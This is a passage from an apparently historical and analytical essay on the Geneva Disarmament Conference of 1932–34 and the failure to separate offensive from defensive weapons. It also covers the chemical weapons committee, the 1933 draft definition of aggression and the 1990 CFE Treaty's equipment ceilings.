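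Captain Liddell Hart, who had helped to promote qualitative disarmament, answered this argument in July 1932. He said that if nobody could attack successfully, there would be no invasion and so no need for a counter-attack, and that only a potential aggressor would lose by giving up tanks and heavy guns. The reply is good up to a point, because a defender can need a weapon and still gain from a ban that weakens the attacker more. But it holds only if an invasion without those weapons would fail. Liddell Hart himself thought that an army too small to man its whole frontier would leave gaps that an attacker could pass through without greatly outnumbering it. A country in that position would still need a way to drive the invader out.

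The same reasoning applies to weapons that look purely defensive, since an invader has to hold captured ground. In October 1973, Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal and used portable anti-tank missiles against the Israeli tanks that tried to drive them back. Biddle notes that Israel's tank losses inspired several articles about technology and the relative advantage of offence and defence, including one entitled "Burying the Blitzkrieg", although the missiles had helped the side that attacked first.

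Fortifications can also help an aggressor by freeing troops to attack somewhere else, even though, as the Belgians had told the Land Commission, a fortress cannot itself invade anybody. Suppose a state has twenty divisions and needs twelve to guard one frontier. If concrete forts allow five divisions to do the same job, the state can attack another neighbour with fifteen divisions instead of eight. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) includes this point in a summary of the case against classifying technologies.

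A classification also has to work at every scale. If the machine gun is defensive because it helps a company hold a trench, it should also help an army defend its front and a state defend its territory. But Jonathan Shimshoni, a critic whom Biddle quotes at length, argued that an army on the defensive may rely on many local attacks, and that a state fighting to defend itself may launch large offensives. A weapon's effect in a skirmish therefore does not determine its effect in the war.

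### The same weapon in different surroundings

An army that succeeds on one terrain can fail on another. Blagden points out that the German army seized France fairly easily but could not do the same across the English Channel. American equipment was less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than it would presumably have been in central Europe. Widespread thermal-imaging cameras might have made the jungle less of an obstacle, but they would not necessarily be as useful in the open ocean.

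Doctrine, the way an army plans to use its forces, matters just as much. According to Biddle, Fuller complained that the first tanks were wasted by being "thrown into the mud" to support old-fashioned infantry attacks. Fuller later worked out that a defender might stop a tank attack with separate anti-tank positions, spread in depth, which would slow and wear down the attackers until a mobile reserve could strike them from the side. Biddle found in his survey that a recurring idea in this literature is that shallow, passive defences give an attacker great opportunities, while defence in depth with counter-attacks gives very few. In a later book, *Military Power*, Biddle argued that the way armies use their forces affects the result of land wars as much as the forces' size and technology.

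Tanks have been linked to both offensive and defensive advantage. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, observes that the conventional view holds that tanks gave attackers the advantage in the 1930s. Yet scholars also describe the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had huge numbers of tanks, as favouring the defender even without nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests that Germany may have learned to use tanks before its opponents did. That would have made Germany stronger, but it would not necessarily have made attack easier than defence for states that all used tanks well.

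Weapons also work in combination, so it is hard to label any one of them on its own. Liddell Hart counted tanks, heavy guns and aircraft as offensive because they could defeat or bypass entrenched machine guns, and anti-tank guns as defensive because they protected the machine guns from tanks. These labels fit only if the machine guns are in the defender's trenches. Once an invader has dug in on captured ground, his machine guns and anti-tank guns protect what he has taken, and the defender needs tanks and heavy guns to break through.

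Later theorists tried to classify more general features, on the principle that mobility favours attack and firepower favours defence. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) rejected this too. As Blagden summarises the argument, both sides need mobility and firepower. Attackers use mobility to concentrate forces and exploit a breakthrough, while defenders use it to reinforce threatened points, withdraw in good order and counter-attack. Firepower helps defenders slow the advance and helps attackers break through before reinforcements arrive.

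### Conflicting definitions

In 1984 Jack Levy reviewed the literature on the offence-defence balance and concluded that the concept was "too vague and encompassing to be useful". In a passage Biddle reproduces, Levy complained that scholars rarely defined the balance explicitly, gave definitions that often contradicted each other, and classified historical periods inconsistently.

Heavy artillery shows how this happens. Writers who judge weapons by whether they help armies move usually count it as offensive, because it destroys the fortifications in their way. But it also provides firepower, which is supposed to favour the defender. Liddell Hart put heavy guns on the offensive side, yet he also described artillery as "an automatic military brake", because a bombardment heavy enough to destroy dense trenches left the ground impassable for the attackers. An article in The Spectator (1920)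 that drew on Fuller called the heavy gun "only offensive" while blaming it for making a war of movement more difficult. The same article called the tank "at once defensive and offensive".

These writers agreed about what a heavy gun does but disagreed about which effect should decide whether it is called offensive or defensive, so further tests on concrete would not have settled the dispute. The Naval Commission had faced the same problem when it had to decide whether "offensive" meant a sudden invasion or any attack during a war.

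### A measure that needs two states

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, who defend the idea of an offence-defence balance, proposed a more exact definition in 1998. They treat the balance as a ratio:

*offence-defence balance = what the attacker must spend to succeed ÷ what the defender spends*

If a defender spends 100 and an attacker must spend 300 to overcome that defence, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favours the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides make the best possible use of their technology, so poor generalship does not change the ratio.

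A hypothetical case shows how one weapon can have opposite effects on this ratio. A state is considering attacking one of two neighbours, each of which spends 100 on its army. The western neighbour has a short frontier across open ground, with a continuous line of trenches. The eastern neighbour has a long frontier through marshes and too few troops to man all of it, but the ground behind the frontier is firm and has good roads.

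Tanks can cross the western trenches, so they make an attack there easier. They cannot cross the eastern marshes, so the attacker's infantry must cross without them. On the far side, the infantry meets the defender's tanks, which have driven there by road.

| | Western neighbour | Eastern neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Defender spends | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker must spend if neither side has tanks | 400 | 250 |
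| Ratio without tanks | 4 | 2.5 |
| Attacker must spend if both sides have tanks | 200 | 350 |
| Ratio with tanks | 2 | 3.5 |

Tanks halve the ratio in the west and raise it by 40 per cent in the east. They therefore favour attack against the western neighbour and defence against the eastern one, even though the vehicle is the same and everyone uses it well.

Suppose the attacker can afford to spend 300. It can conquer only the western neighbour if both sides have tanks, and only the eastern one if a treaty abolishes them. If a commission asked both neighbours whether tanks were especially dangerous to national defence, their honest answers would therefore be opposite.

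The ratio can be calculated only for two particular states and their frontier. An official who had to put the tank on a single list could average the two results, but the average would describe neither frontier and would change if one were given more weight. The ratio also leaves out how much the attacker can spend. An attacker with 500 to spend could conquer either neighbour, with or without tanks. Fearon warns that a state may do well by attacking because it is stronger, not because attack is easy.

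Measuring a real ratio would be difficult because most of the attacks in question never take place. Blagden reports that critics consider it inherently unmeasurable, and that Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, preferred to measure more concrete results, such as the attacker's casualties per unit of territory conquered. Fearon proposed looking at the wars themselves. If roughly equal opponents fight short wars with decisive battles, attack has the advantage, and if they wear each other down for years, defence does. These methods avoid classifying weapons one at a time and adding them up, but they describe campaigns and periods after the event, and the delegates at Geneva needed a list of weapons in advance.

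### Whether a difference of degree is enough for a rule

A supporter of qualitative disarmament could accept nearly all of this and still want a treaty. Every weapon may serve both attack and defence, but some may serve attack more, and lawmakers often draw lines on a continuous scale. For example, they set a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the police enforce it, although driving at 51 km/h is barely more dangerous and the risk also depends on the driver, the car and the weather.

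Speed limits work because driving faster makes a crash worse on practically every road. Some of the proxies at Geneva were similar, since a bigger shell goes through more concrete whoever fires it. The Land Commission agreed unanimously about the guns that could destroy strong permanent forts. A limit would still have been reasonable even though any exact calibre would have been somewhat arbitrary.

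The tank in the invented case is different, because allowing it endangers one neighbour and protects the other. No speed limit could work if driving faster made some roads more dangerous and others safer. The conceptual objection therefore rules out a universal rule only when a weapon favours attack between some pairs of states and defence between others. If the effect varies only in size, governments can still bargain over a threshold.

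The critics have not shown that every weapon shifts between favoring offense and favoring defense in this way. Lieber examined railways, improved artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons, and still concluded that "technology can occasionally favor offense or defense". He mainly found that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This is a reason to doubt that a ban would keep the peace, but it does not show that a ban is impossible to draft.

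Fuller was not consistent either. Biddle points out that much of Fuller's writing classified weapons, and that in 1932 Fuller said the motor car and the tank had restored the offensive as "the stronger form of war". He expected this to last only until defenders found an answer, so he could have said that he was describing a period and not a permanent quality of the tank. But a treaty could also have dealt with weapons for a period. According to The Spectator's *War and Western Civilization* (1932), a review of one of his books, Fuller also opposed qualitative disarmament because it would lead to long wars, and said that the tank had shortened the closing operations of the last war. This objection makes sense only if tanks help attackers win quickly, which was why other people wanted to abolish them.

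An arms agreement could also set different limits for different places, as speed limits vary from road to road. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, defends the theory against most of its critics but suggests giving up the search for a single balance, since there may be different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states. Two neighbours could in principle agree on limits to suit their own frontier. The talks on Conventional Forces in Europe, under way when Biddle wrote in 1989, dealt with one region and aimed to reduce the potential for invasion while leaving states able to resist attack. The 1932 conference had less freedom because it had committed itself to the same prohibitions for every state.

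Negotiators could also regulate how states deploy their weapons. Fearon gives the example of nuclear weapons, which favour defence if they can survive a first strike but tempt an enemy to attack if they sit in bombers on exposed airfields. For some technologies, Fearon suggests, each side's best response may be to match the other's deployment, whether offensive or defensive. Negotiators could then help both sides settle on defensive deployments without deciding whether the weapon itself is offensive. The German complaint about fortresses close to the frontier also concerned deployment.

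None of these arguments applies to the third criterion, because a bomb that falls on a town kills civilians whichever side started the war. The arguments also do not fully explain how the delegations divided on the other two criteria. If the danger of a weapon depends on a country's circumstances, countries in similar circumstances should have tended to agree, but Britain and Italy both pointed to their long coasts and sea routes and still disagreed about capital ships.

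## The view that governments spoiled a usable distinction

Britain and Italy had similar naval needs, but Britain and the Commonwealth had fifteen capital ships while Italy had only a few old ones, which may explain why the two countries disagreed about capital ships. A second explanation of the deadlock, based on differences like this, is that offensive and defensive weapons were distinct enough for a treaty, but each delegation drew the line between them so as to keep its own weapons and get rid of its rivals'. If so, a committee of disinterested engineers might have succeeded.

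### Accusations from inside the commissions

Colonel Strong, the American on the committee of experts for land weapons, thought his colleagues had let politics decide a technical question. Gibson, in *Acting Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, passed on to Washington Strong's account of why they had failed to define tanks and armoured cars:

- The defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them.
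- France did not want any restriction on mechanised warfare.
- Britain feared limits on its lighter fighting vehicles, and on unarmed ones that carried supplies and ammunition.
- Poland and Bulgaria feared losing weapons they might need against a Soviet attack.

Hugh Wilson, another American delegate, made the same accusation openly in the Land Commission. He said the United States would add its own definition of the two vehicles if the commission's report did not define them. The United States also had a motive, which the telegram does not mention. It had proposed abolishing tanks before the three criteria existed, and a clear definition would have made abolition easier. Strong was also reporting what he believed the other experts wanted, not what they had admitted.

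A week later the Soviet delegation made much the same complaint. Its reservation to the Land Commission's report, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), objected to "an interminable series of technical arguments". It said the experts were "only expressing the ideas and wishes of their respective delegations", and did not accuse them of bad work. The delegation saw the debates over calibres, and over whether a tank really differed from a motor vehicle, as preparation for an attack on qualitative disarmament itself. It then gave the answer it thought the commission should have given, which was that a treaty should cover guns above about 100 mm that fired shells of more than 16 kg further than 15 km, and all tanks, armoured cars and armoured trains.

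Hungary, which had no air force, similarly complained that the Air Commission had concentrated on complicated technical details whose connection with the problem was "exceedingly vague".

These accusations are somewhat credible because they came from governments with little reason to help each other. The United States did not recognise the Soviet Union, for example. But each accuser also thought that what it had already proposed was the honest technical answer.

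### The case for a good-enough distinction

Captain Liddell Hart thought armies had become less capable of a successful attack since 1918 because they had more machine guns and light automatic weapons, less heavy artillery, and too few new tanks to offset these changes. He called the weapons that could still open a defended line "tin-openers". On this view, the commissions only had to identify the few weapons that a breakthrough depended on, rather than classify every weapon.

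Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, said that nobody could draw a fine line between offensive and defensive weapons, but that practical people could still see that some weapons lay well to one side of it. The Land Commission's unanimous finding about the heaviest siege guns supports him. But the delegations disagreed about the guns that armies used most, so a treaty limited to the clear cases would not have covered those guns.

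Liddell Hart was not consistent about tanks. A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review reports that he argued mechanised forces were more valuable to the defender than to the attacker. The reviewer agreed for the time being, since a tank much heavier than seven tons was unwieldy and broke bridges, while a lighter one could not carry enough armour. But the reviewer thought tougher alloys might solve this problem and change the balance. If Liddell Hart was right about mechanised forces, a ban on tanks would have hurt defenders more than attackers.

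Ter Borg (1992), in *Reducing Offensive Capabilities*, blames the military experts of the major powers for the failure of the 1932 proposal. Most of its supporters wanted above all to prevent a lightning attack by banning the tanks and bombers it would require. Fuller and Winston Churchill had no doubt about which weapons to promote when they wanted to restore the power of the offensive, but when others proposed to abolish those weapons, they would not fully accept that offensive and defensive weapons could be told apart. Ter Borg concludes that the experts threw away a chance to prevent war "in order to save a handful of experimental tanks", and that Hitler then acquired the weapons the conference had failed to ban.

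The charge of inconsistency is fair, because anyone who can choose weapons for a breakthrough should be able to list them for a ban. But it does not quite refute Fuller, who could believe both that tanks helped attackers and that defenders needed them to counter-attack. "Handful" is accurate for Britain, which had very few of its newest medium tanks, but the United States told the conference that its proposals would affect about 900 of its own tanks, which it was willing to give up.

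Ter Borg's claim about the Second World War is more doubtful. According to Davies, French intelligence knew that Germany was already breaking the Treaty of Versailles by secretly acquiring forbidden weapons and training pilots in the Soviet Union. A general ban would have faced the same enforcement problem.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained in 1978 why even an imperfect distinction might help. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they may arm in response even if nobody wants a war. The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether forces meant for defence look different from those meant for attack, which gives four possible cases.

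| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look the same** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may gain by striking first. | One state's arms still worry its neighbours, but all of them can be fairly safe. Jervis thought most of history was like this. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states buy defensive arms, and a state that buys offensive ones gives itself away. |

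Supporters of qualitative disarmament were trying to reach the safest case. A ban on tanks would have made attack harder. It would also have made violations alarming. If every law-abiding state had given up its tanks, a government caught building one would have worried its neighbours, even though tanks can also be used in defence. The breach itself would have been the warning, provided the neighbours discovered it in time, so the rule did not need a perfect classification of weapons.

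Jervis also answered the argument that defenders need tanks for counter-attacks. Well-used French tanks might have stopped the German breakthrough in 1940, but France would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany would have needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had had none. This suggests testing a weapon by asking who would still want it if the other side gave it up. The test works less well for a country that an enemy could invade without tanks.

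Jervis accepted that no simple definition of offensive and defensive weapons was possible, and that ships and tactical aircraft were especially hard to classify. Even a peaceful state might want offensive weapons if defence cost too much, if it had to recover lost territory, or if it had promised to attack in support of another country. France had allies in eastern Europe, so its wish to keep tanks was not necessarily a sign of bad faith. Jervis concluded that treaties of this kind were rare either because states did not always want to make others secure, or because offensive weapons were hard to identify.

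### What delegations condemned and what they owned

If governments were protecting their arsenals, we would expect each to have condemned the weapons it lacked and defended the ones it had. The table compares the main delegations' judgments with their countries' forces.

| Delegation | Weapons it said met at least one criterion | Its own position | Fit with self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All tanks, submarines, carriers and military aircraft; capital ships above 10,000 tons with guns over 11 inches | The Treaty of Versailles denied it these weapons | Close |
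| France | Tanks from 70 tons; capital ships above an unstated size | Had many lighter tanks, and a large submarine fleet that it defended | Close |
| Britain | Tanks from about 20 to 25 tons; submarines, as a threat to civilians | Relied on battleships and lighter tanks, but also had submarines | Close, except on submarines |
| United States | All tanks; mobile guns above 155 mm; submarines | Had all of these; defended its battleships and carriers | Mixed |
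| Italy | Capital ships; carriers; nearly all aeroplanes with two or more seats | Had a few old battleships, no carriers and a large air force | Mixed |
| Japan | Carriers | Had carriers, and also the battleships and submarines it defended | Poor |
| Soviet Union | All tanks, submarines, carriers and military aircraft | Had no carriers, but was building tanks and aircraft in large numbers | Poor |

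Like Germany's limit for capital ships, the limits that France and the Soviet Union proposed would just have spared their own equipment. The heaviest French tank, the Char 2C, weighed about 69 tons, and France set its limit at 70. The Soviet delegation wanted to restrict large warships with guns over 12 inches, and Soviet battleships carried 12-inch guns. Technical analysis is unlikely to have produced all three results by chance.

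Japan might have gained from its position on carriers, even though it looks like a sacrifice. Its delegation argued that shore-based aircraft could defend a coast better and more cheaply than carriers could. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have had no air bases near Japan. If both navies had given up their carriers, Japan would still have had aircraft over its home waters.

Similar reasoning explains why Britain and the United States were willing to give up submarines. Suppose two navies have fifty submarines each, but one has fifteen battleships and the other has three. Abolishing submarines takes the same number of vessels from each navy, but it removes the weaker navy's best means of sinking the stronger one's battleships. Governments therefore had reason to consider who would be stronger after a ban, as well as who owned more of the weapon.

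A delegation could also make a generous offer because it expected others to refuse. This may explain some of the Soviet proposals, though their wording does not prove it. Other delegations left better evidence of tactical thinking. Louis Aubert, who put the French case on tanks, privately called the central idea of the French plan for a League force "unreal", except "as a tactic". Davies, who quotes him, also quotes the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, as saying it was "not very material" whether other nations believed the British case, provided it reached the British public.

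This explanation is too flexible, because self-interest can account for almost any vote. A government that defends its weapons can be read as protecting them, one that condemns them as expecting to gain from a ban, and one that offers to give up everything as insincere. The table also doesn't rule out honest disagreement. Countries with long sea routes buy battleships because they think they need them, so a delegate who sincerely believes battleships are defensive will often come from a country that has some.

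Timing and inconsistency are better evidence of bad faith. The American government had settled on its limit for guns at least twenty days before the conference adopted the criteria. The French had apparently reversed their view of which tanks were offensive. Italy said submarines would be offensive only if capital ships disappeared, which sounds more like a bargaining position than a technical judgment. At least some delegations had decided what they wanted before they considered the technical question.

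### From the German list to the British draft

After the commissions reported, governments began to write limits of their own.

| Date | Proposal | Mobile guns | Tanks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1932 | German list | Ban above about 100 mm, or with a useful range over 15 km | Ban all | Ban all military aircraft |
| 22 June 1932 | Hoover plan | Ban large guns | Ban all | Ban bombers and all bombing |
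| 7 July 1932 | British reply | Ban above 155 mm | Ban above 20 tons | Ban bombing, within limits to be agreed; restrict weight and numbers |
| 23 July 1932 | Conference resolution | Fix a maximum calibre later | Fix a maximum weight later | Ban bombing once governments agree how to enforce this |
| 16 March 1933 | British draft convention | New guns up to 105 mm; keep existing guns up to 155 mm | Ban above 16 tons | Ban bombing except for policing remote regions; limit most aeroplanes to 3 tons |

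For its list, Germany used the Naval Commission's reworded question and answered it largely with the terms of the Treaty of Versailles. The list also covered submarines, aircraft carriers, capital ships above 10,000 tons, and fortresses less than 15 km from a frontier.

President Hoover wanted to "cut through the brush" and reduce the world's armaments by nearly a third. His plan banned tanks, large mobile guns and bombers, but only reduced the number and tonnage of warships. It kept the distinction between land and naval weapons that Washington had wanted since the spring. It included no test for identifying a bomber, although the Air Commission had just failed to find one.

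Hoover also proposed to cut armies by a third, but only the part above a "police component" based on the army allowed to Germany, which was 100,000 men for about 65 million people. A hypothetical country of 40 million with an army of 300,000 would have a police component of about 62,000, so it would have to cut a third of the remaining 238,000, or about 79,000 men. A hypothetical country of 120 million with an army of 140,000 would cut nobody, because its police component would be about 185,000. Hoover would have adjusted the formula for colonial powers, but these examples show why Davies considers the plan much harder on France than on the United States.

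Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union supported the plan. France objected that it offered no security, but Davies thinks British hostility did more to defeat it. On 7 July the British government praised Hoover's principles but insisted on keeping tanks up to 20 tons. It also rejected a cut in the number of battleships, because its navy had duties in distant parts of the world. Instead it proposed limiting each one to 22,000 tons and 11-inch guns, though in May its delegation had said that the size of capital ships was outside the Naval Commission's task. The proposal was meant largely to save money and did not require Britain to call battleships offensive.

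In its resolution of 23 July, the conference declared that "a primary objective shall be to reduce the means of attack". It promised limits on guns and tanks, but after nearly six months it had still not set the figures, which were the most important part. Germany withdrew because the conference had not recognised its equality of rights. It returned after Britain, France and the United States signed a declaration in December that promised equality within a system of security for all nations. Hitler had become chancellor by the time the conference resumed on 31 January 1933.

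The British draft of March 1933, published in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), finally set numerical limits. States would have had to destroy tanks above 16 tons and mobile guns above 155 mm in stages over three years. The draft also defined a tank, in almost the same words that many delegations had supported in the Land Commission.

### Why the limits were bargains

The British draft defined a tank and set a maximum weight, and an inspector could have applied both. But neither distinguished offensive tanks from defensive ones, so definition may still have been the real obstacle.

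In the Land Commission, Britain and its supporters had treated tanks of about 10 to 20 tons as a single class. The new limit divided that class at 16 tons. The draft cited no new evidence about what such tanks could do, but 16 tons was about the weight of Britain's newest medium tanks. The draft also left tanks below the limit for later negotiation.

The rules for guns were also a compromise. An army could have kept a 120 mm gun made in 1932 but could not have replaced it with an identical one. A gun's age doesn't determine whether it helps an attacker, but the rule spared governments the cost of scrapping their existing guns at once. The draft also treated a 4.5-inch (about 114 mm) gun as equivalent to a 105 mm one where 4.5 inches was a country's standard calibre. This suited the British army, which used 4.5-inch howitzers.

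Other limits in the draft were far from what delegations had said about offensive weapons. It allowed aeroplanes of up to 3 tons, about twice the limit that seven states had suggested in the Air Commission, and made exceptions for troop-carriers and flying boats. In July 1932 Britain had wanted to abolish submarines or limit them to 250 tons. Eight months later its draft would have let navies build them up to 2,000 tons, the figure Japan had called its minimum.

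Someone could therefore draft a treaty even though the delegations had not agreed on what was offensive. Governments could have accepted a figure they could all tolerate without agreeing on why it was right. To that extent the critics of the delegations were correct. But they were wrong if they thought honest experts could have worked out the figure from the three criteria, because choosing it meant deciding how much each country would give up and what it would get in return.

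The difficulty of definition also remained. The draft made the abolition of military aircraft depend on effective supervision of civil aviation, because airliners could also carry bombs. Even the agreed parts of the text were only one government's proposals, and perhaps not wholly serious ones. Foreign Office officials, quoted by Davies, called the plan "simply a demonstration for internal consumption".

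The bargain broke down over equality and security. The draft would have replaced the Versailles restrictions and given Germany equal land forces within five years. Davies reports that the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, officially welcomed the plan but was horrified that it would release Germany automatically. In June 1933 France asked for a four-year trial of the supervision system, and Britain agreed in September under American pressure. Germany left the conference for good on 14 October 1933. Talks about supervised German rearmament continued until the following spring, and the conference adjourned for the last time on 11 June 1934.

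## The view that the wrong thing was being defined

A third explanation of the deadlock is that the deadlocked commissions went wrong by looking for the danger in the weapon itself. Two facts support this explanation. The British draft of 1933 limited tanks and guns although governments had never agreed which of them were offensive, and the committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons had reached agreement in two weeks. On this view, a definition can work if it rests on the purpose for which people make or use something, or on features that inspectors can count, with governments bargaining over the numbers. Negotiators later tried both methods.

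### Poison gas and germs in 1932

The special committee had fourteen members, including all the great powers, and met seven times between 18 and 31 May. Its report, the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), shows how the committee avoided the arguments that delayed the other commissions.

The committee needed only one of the three criteria for gas. Its members all agreed that gas threatened civilians, because the people who release it can no longer control it and it may drift a long way. Most of them also considered gas specifically offensive, but some thought it worked equally well in attack and defence. The committee saw no point in discussing the disagreement.

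The committee also based its definition on use. It held that chemicals become weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them", because many have peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, is a war gas but also disinfects drinking water. The committee therefore proposed to prohibit the use of harmful substances to injure an adversary. This ban would cover poisoning a well the enemy might drink from, even away from any battle, but not an army's medicines, disinfectants or rat poison.

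The committee defined the prohibited substances as anything that could harm people or animals, whether natural or synthetic, solid, liquid or gas, including curare and snake venom. It refused to list them by chemical composition because a list would miss whatever chemists discovered next. It also refused to set a threshold of harmfulness. Grading substances would have taken a long time and needed constant revision, and soldiers exposed to a permitted gas might report in good faith that it was a forbidden one. The Land Commission could not have done the same, because a rule for guns without a threshold would have abolished all artillery.

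One delegation pointed out that tear gas did not really threaten civilians, and that the police might sometimes use it to avoid bloodshed. The committee accepted police use but kept tear gas in the wartime ban, so the same canister would be lawful or unlawful depending on whether it was used for policing or in war.

Some exceptions depended on design. Ordinary explosives give off poisonous gases such as carbon monoxide, and the committee exempted these gases unless the explosive was designed or used to produce them. It also exempted smoke screens that were harmless in normal use. The only devices it condemned were those "specially constructed" for chemical warfare, and it noted that there were few of them.

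The committee also condemned projectiles intended to cause fires, but exempted those designed for defence against aircraft, provided that armies used them for nothing else. This exemption separated defensive from offensive use, which the other commissions had failed to do, and it relied on the target as well as the design of the projectile.

The committee also had an easier subject, so its success does not prove that its method was better. Nobody felt moral revulsion at a 155 mm gun, but the committee's members condemned flame-throwers for their cruelty, and germ warfare because it revolted "the conscience of humanity", whether or not either met the three criteria.

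The agreement also required less of governments. The committee deliberately left open how governments would carry out the ban. The Soviet delegation wanted to prohibit peacetime preparations too, and objected that the committee had mostly restated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of gas in war but still awaited ratification by several states. A government could promise not to use gas and still keep its chemicals and factories, but it would have had to scrap its tanks if it had accepted a ban on them.

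### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the idea from use to possession. It defines a toxic chemical by its effects, much as the 1932 committee did. In the text published by the University of Oslo, the term covers any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals by interfering with life processes.

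Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose that the convention does not prohibit and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, calls this rule the general purpose criterion. The convention lists permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, so a new poison falls under the ban as soon as someone makes it for any other purpose.

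The second test matters because it lets an inspector, who cannot see intentions, check a claim about purpose by weighing what is in the store. A waterworks that uses 20 tonnes of chlorine a year might keep 10 tonnes in store, and both the chemical and the amount fit the purpose. If an army depot with no water to treat holds 500 tonnes, its commander may call the chlorine disinfectant, but the quantity is evidence against that. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but not a tonne.

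Checking a stock against its stated purpose works less well when the lawful stock is large. A chemical plant that needs 500 tonnes of chlorine could divert five tonnes to a weapons programme without its stock looking odd. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly covers this gap by also counting munitions "specifically designed" to release toxic chemicals as weapons, even when empty. It also keeps the 1932 compromise on tear gas by barring states from using riot control agents as a method of warfare. Like some recent AI rules, the general purpose criterion is a function-based definition, but it includes a physical check on the holder's claims.

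### Defining the act of aggression

In 1933 some delegates at Geneva tried to define the aggressor's act and leave the weapons out of it. The idea came from the Soviet delegation, and a committee of seventeen states under Nikolaos Politis, a Greek diplomat, drafted a text. According to the League of Nations' *Report of the Committee on Security Questions* (1933), the aggressor would be the first state to do any of five things:

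- declare war on another state;
- invade its territory, with or without a declaration of war;
- attack its territory, ships or aircraft;
- blockade its coasts or ports;
- support armed bands that had invaded it, or refuse to do everything in its power to deprive them of help.

Because the draft named as aggressor only the first state to commit one of the five acts, a state that had been invaded could invade in return without becoming an aggressor, and nobody had to decide whether its tanks were offensive. Under the draft, a revolution in a neighbouring country, a boycott or a dispute over debts could not justify any of the five acts.

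Germany, Hungary, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and Britain preferred a flexible definition that would let an international body consider all the circumstances. They thought a rigid rule might not fit the facts of some cases. The fifth act gave their view some support. A government with a remote, thinly populated frontier might be unable to stop armed bands, and the committee admitted that someone would have to judge each case. Supporters of the draft replied that a precise rule would make it harder to excuse an aggressor for political reasons.

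Any such rule depends on establishing who acted first. If two armies exchange fire across a river at night, each government will blame the other. The committee therefore adopted a Belgian plan for commissions to establish the facts. But each government would choose the members of its own commission from a list and decide what they could investigate, and the commissions could not give a legal opinion.

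The drafters meant the definition to be part of the general disarmament convention, which governments never concluded. Even if the definition had come into force, it would have identified most aggressors only after they had attacked. That might have helped other states decide whom to support, but it would not have removed the means of a surprise attack, which was the aim of qualitative disarmament.

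### Counting weapons in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe came closer to the aim of 1932. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. Its preamble commits them to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993). The treaty sets equal ceilings for the two alliances on five types of equipment, without classifying any weapon as offensive. The table compares these ceilings with the forces the alliances declared at signature, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists.

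| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Warsaw Pact, declared | NATO, declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Other armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

By these figures, the Warsaw Pact had to give up about 13,000 tanks and NATO about 5,000. Each side could keep enough tanks for counter-attacks, but not a large numerical advantage.

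The negotiators still had to define what they were counting, and they faced several of the problems that had defeated the experts in 1932.

| Problem | Positions in 1932–33 | Rule in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles are tanks? | Weight limits from 16 to 70 tons, or all tanks | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm |
| What about armoured cars? | Experts found no precise technical difference | New wheeled vehicles count as tanks if they meet the other tests |
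| Which guns? | Limits from about 100 to 250 mm | All artillery of 100 mm and above |
| Which aircraft? | Bombing and scouting units used the same aeroplanes | Armed aircraft, and any version of the same model |

The 1990 threshold for artillery was about the same as the Soviet figure of 1932, and the one for tanks was close to the British figure of 1933. But in 1932 a government would have had to scrap weapons above the threshold or hand them over, whereas in 1990 each one counted toward a ceiling of 20,000. Governments could therefore accept a low threshold without losing the weapon, and had less reason to argue over the exact figure.

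Small changes to the 16.5-tonne threshold would also have affected few tanks, because most tanks in 1990 weighed more than twice that much. To stop armies from building slightly lighter tanks instead, the treaty put other armoured vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a 75 mm gun in a separate category and allowed each alliance only 1,500 of them. A protocol listed existing models by name, which saved officials from arguing about each one.

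The treaty also limited where weapons could be kept. Each alliance could keep no more than 16,500 of its tanks in active units, and no more than 10,300 of those in a central zone that stretched from Britain and France to Kiev. The rest had to go into storage or stay outside that zone. Governments exchanged data on their forces every year, and inspectors from other states could visit to count the equipment.

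### Moving and relabelling equipment

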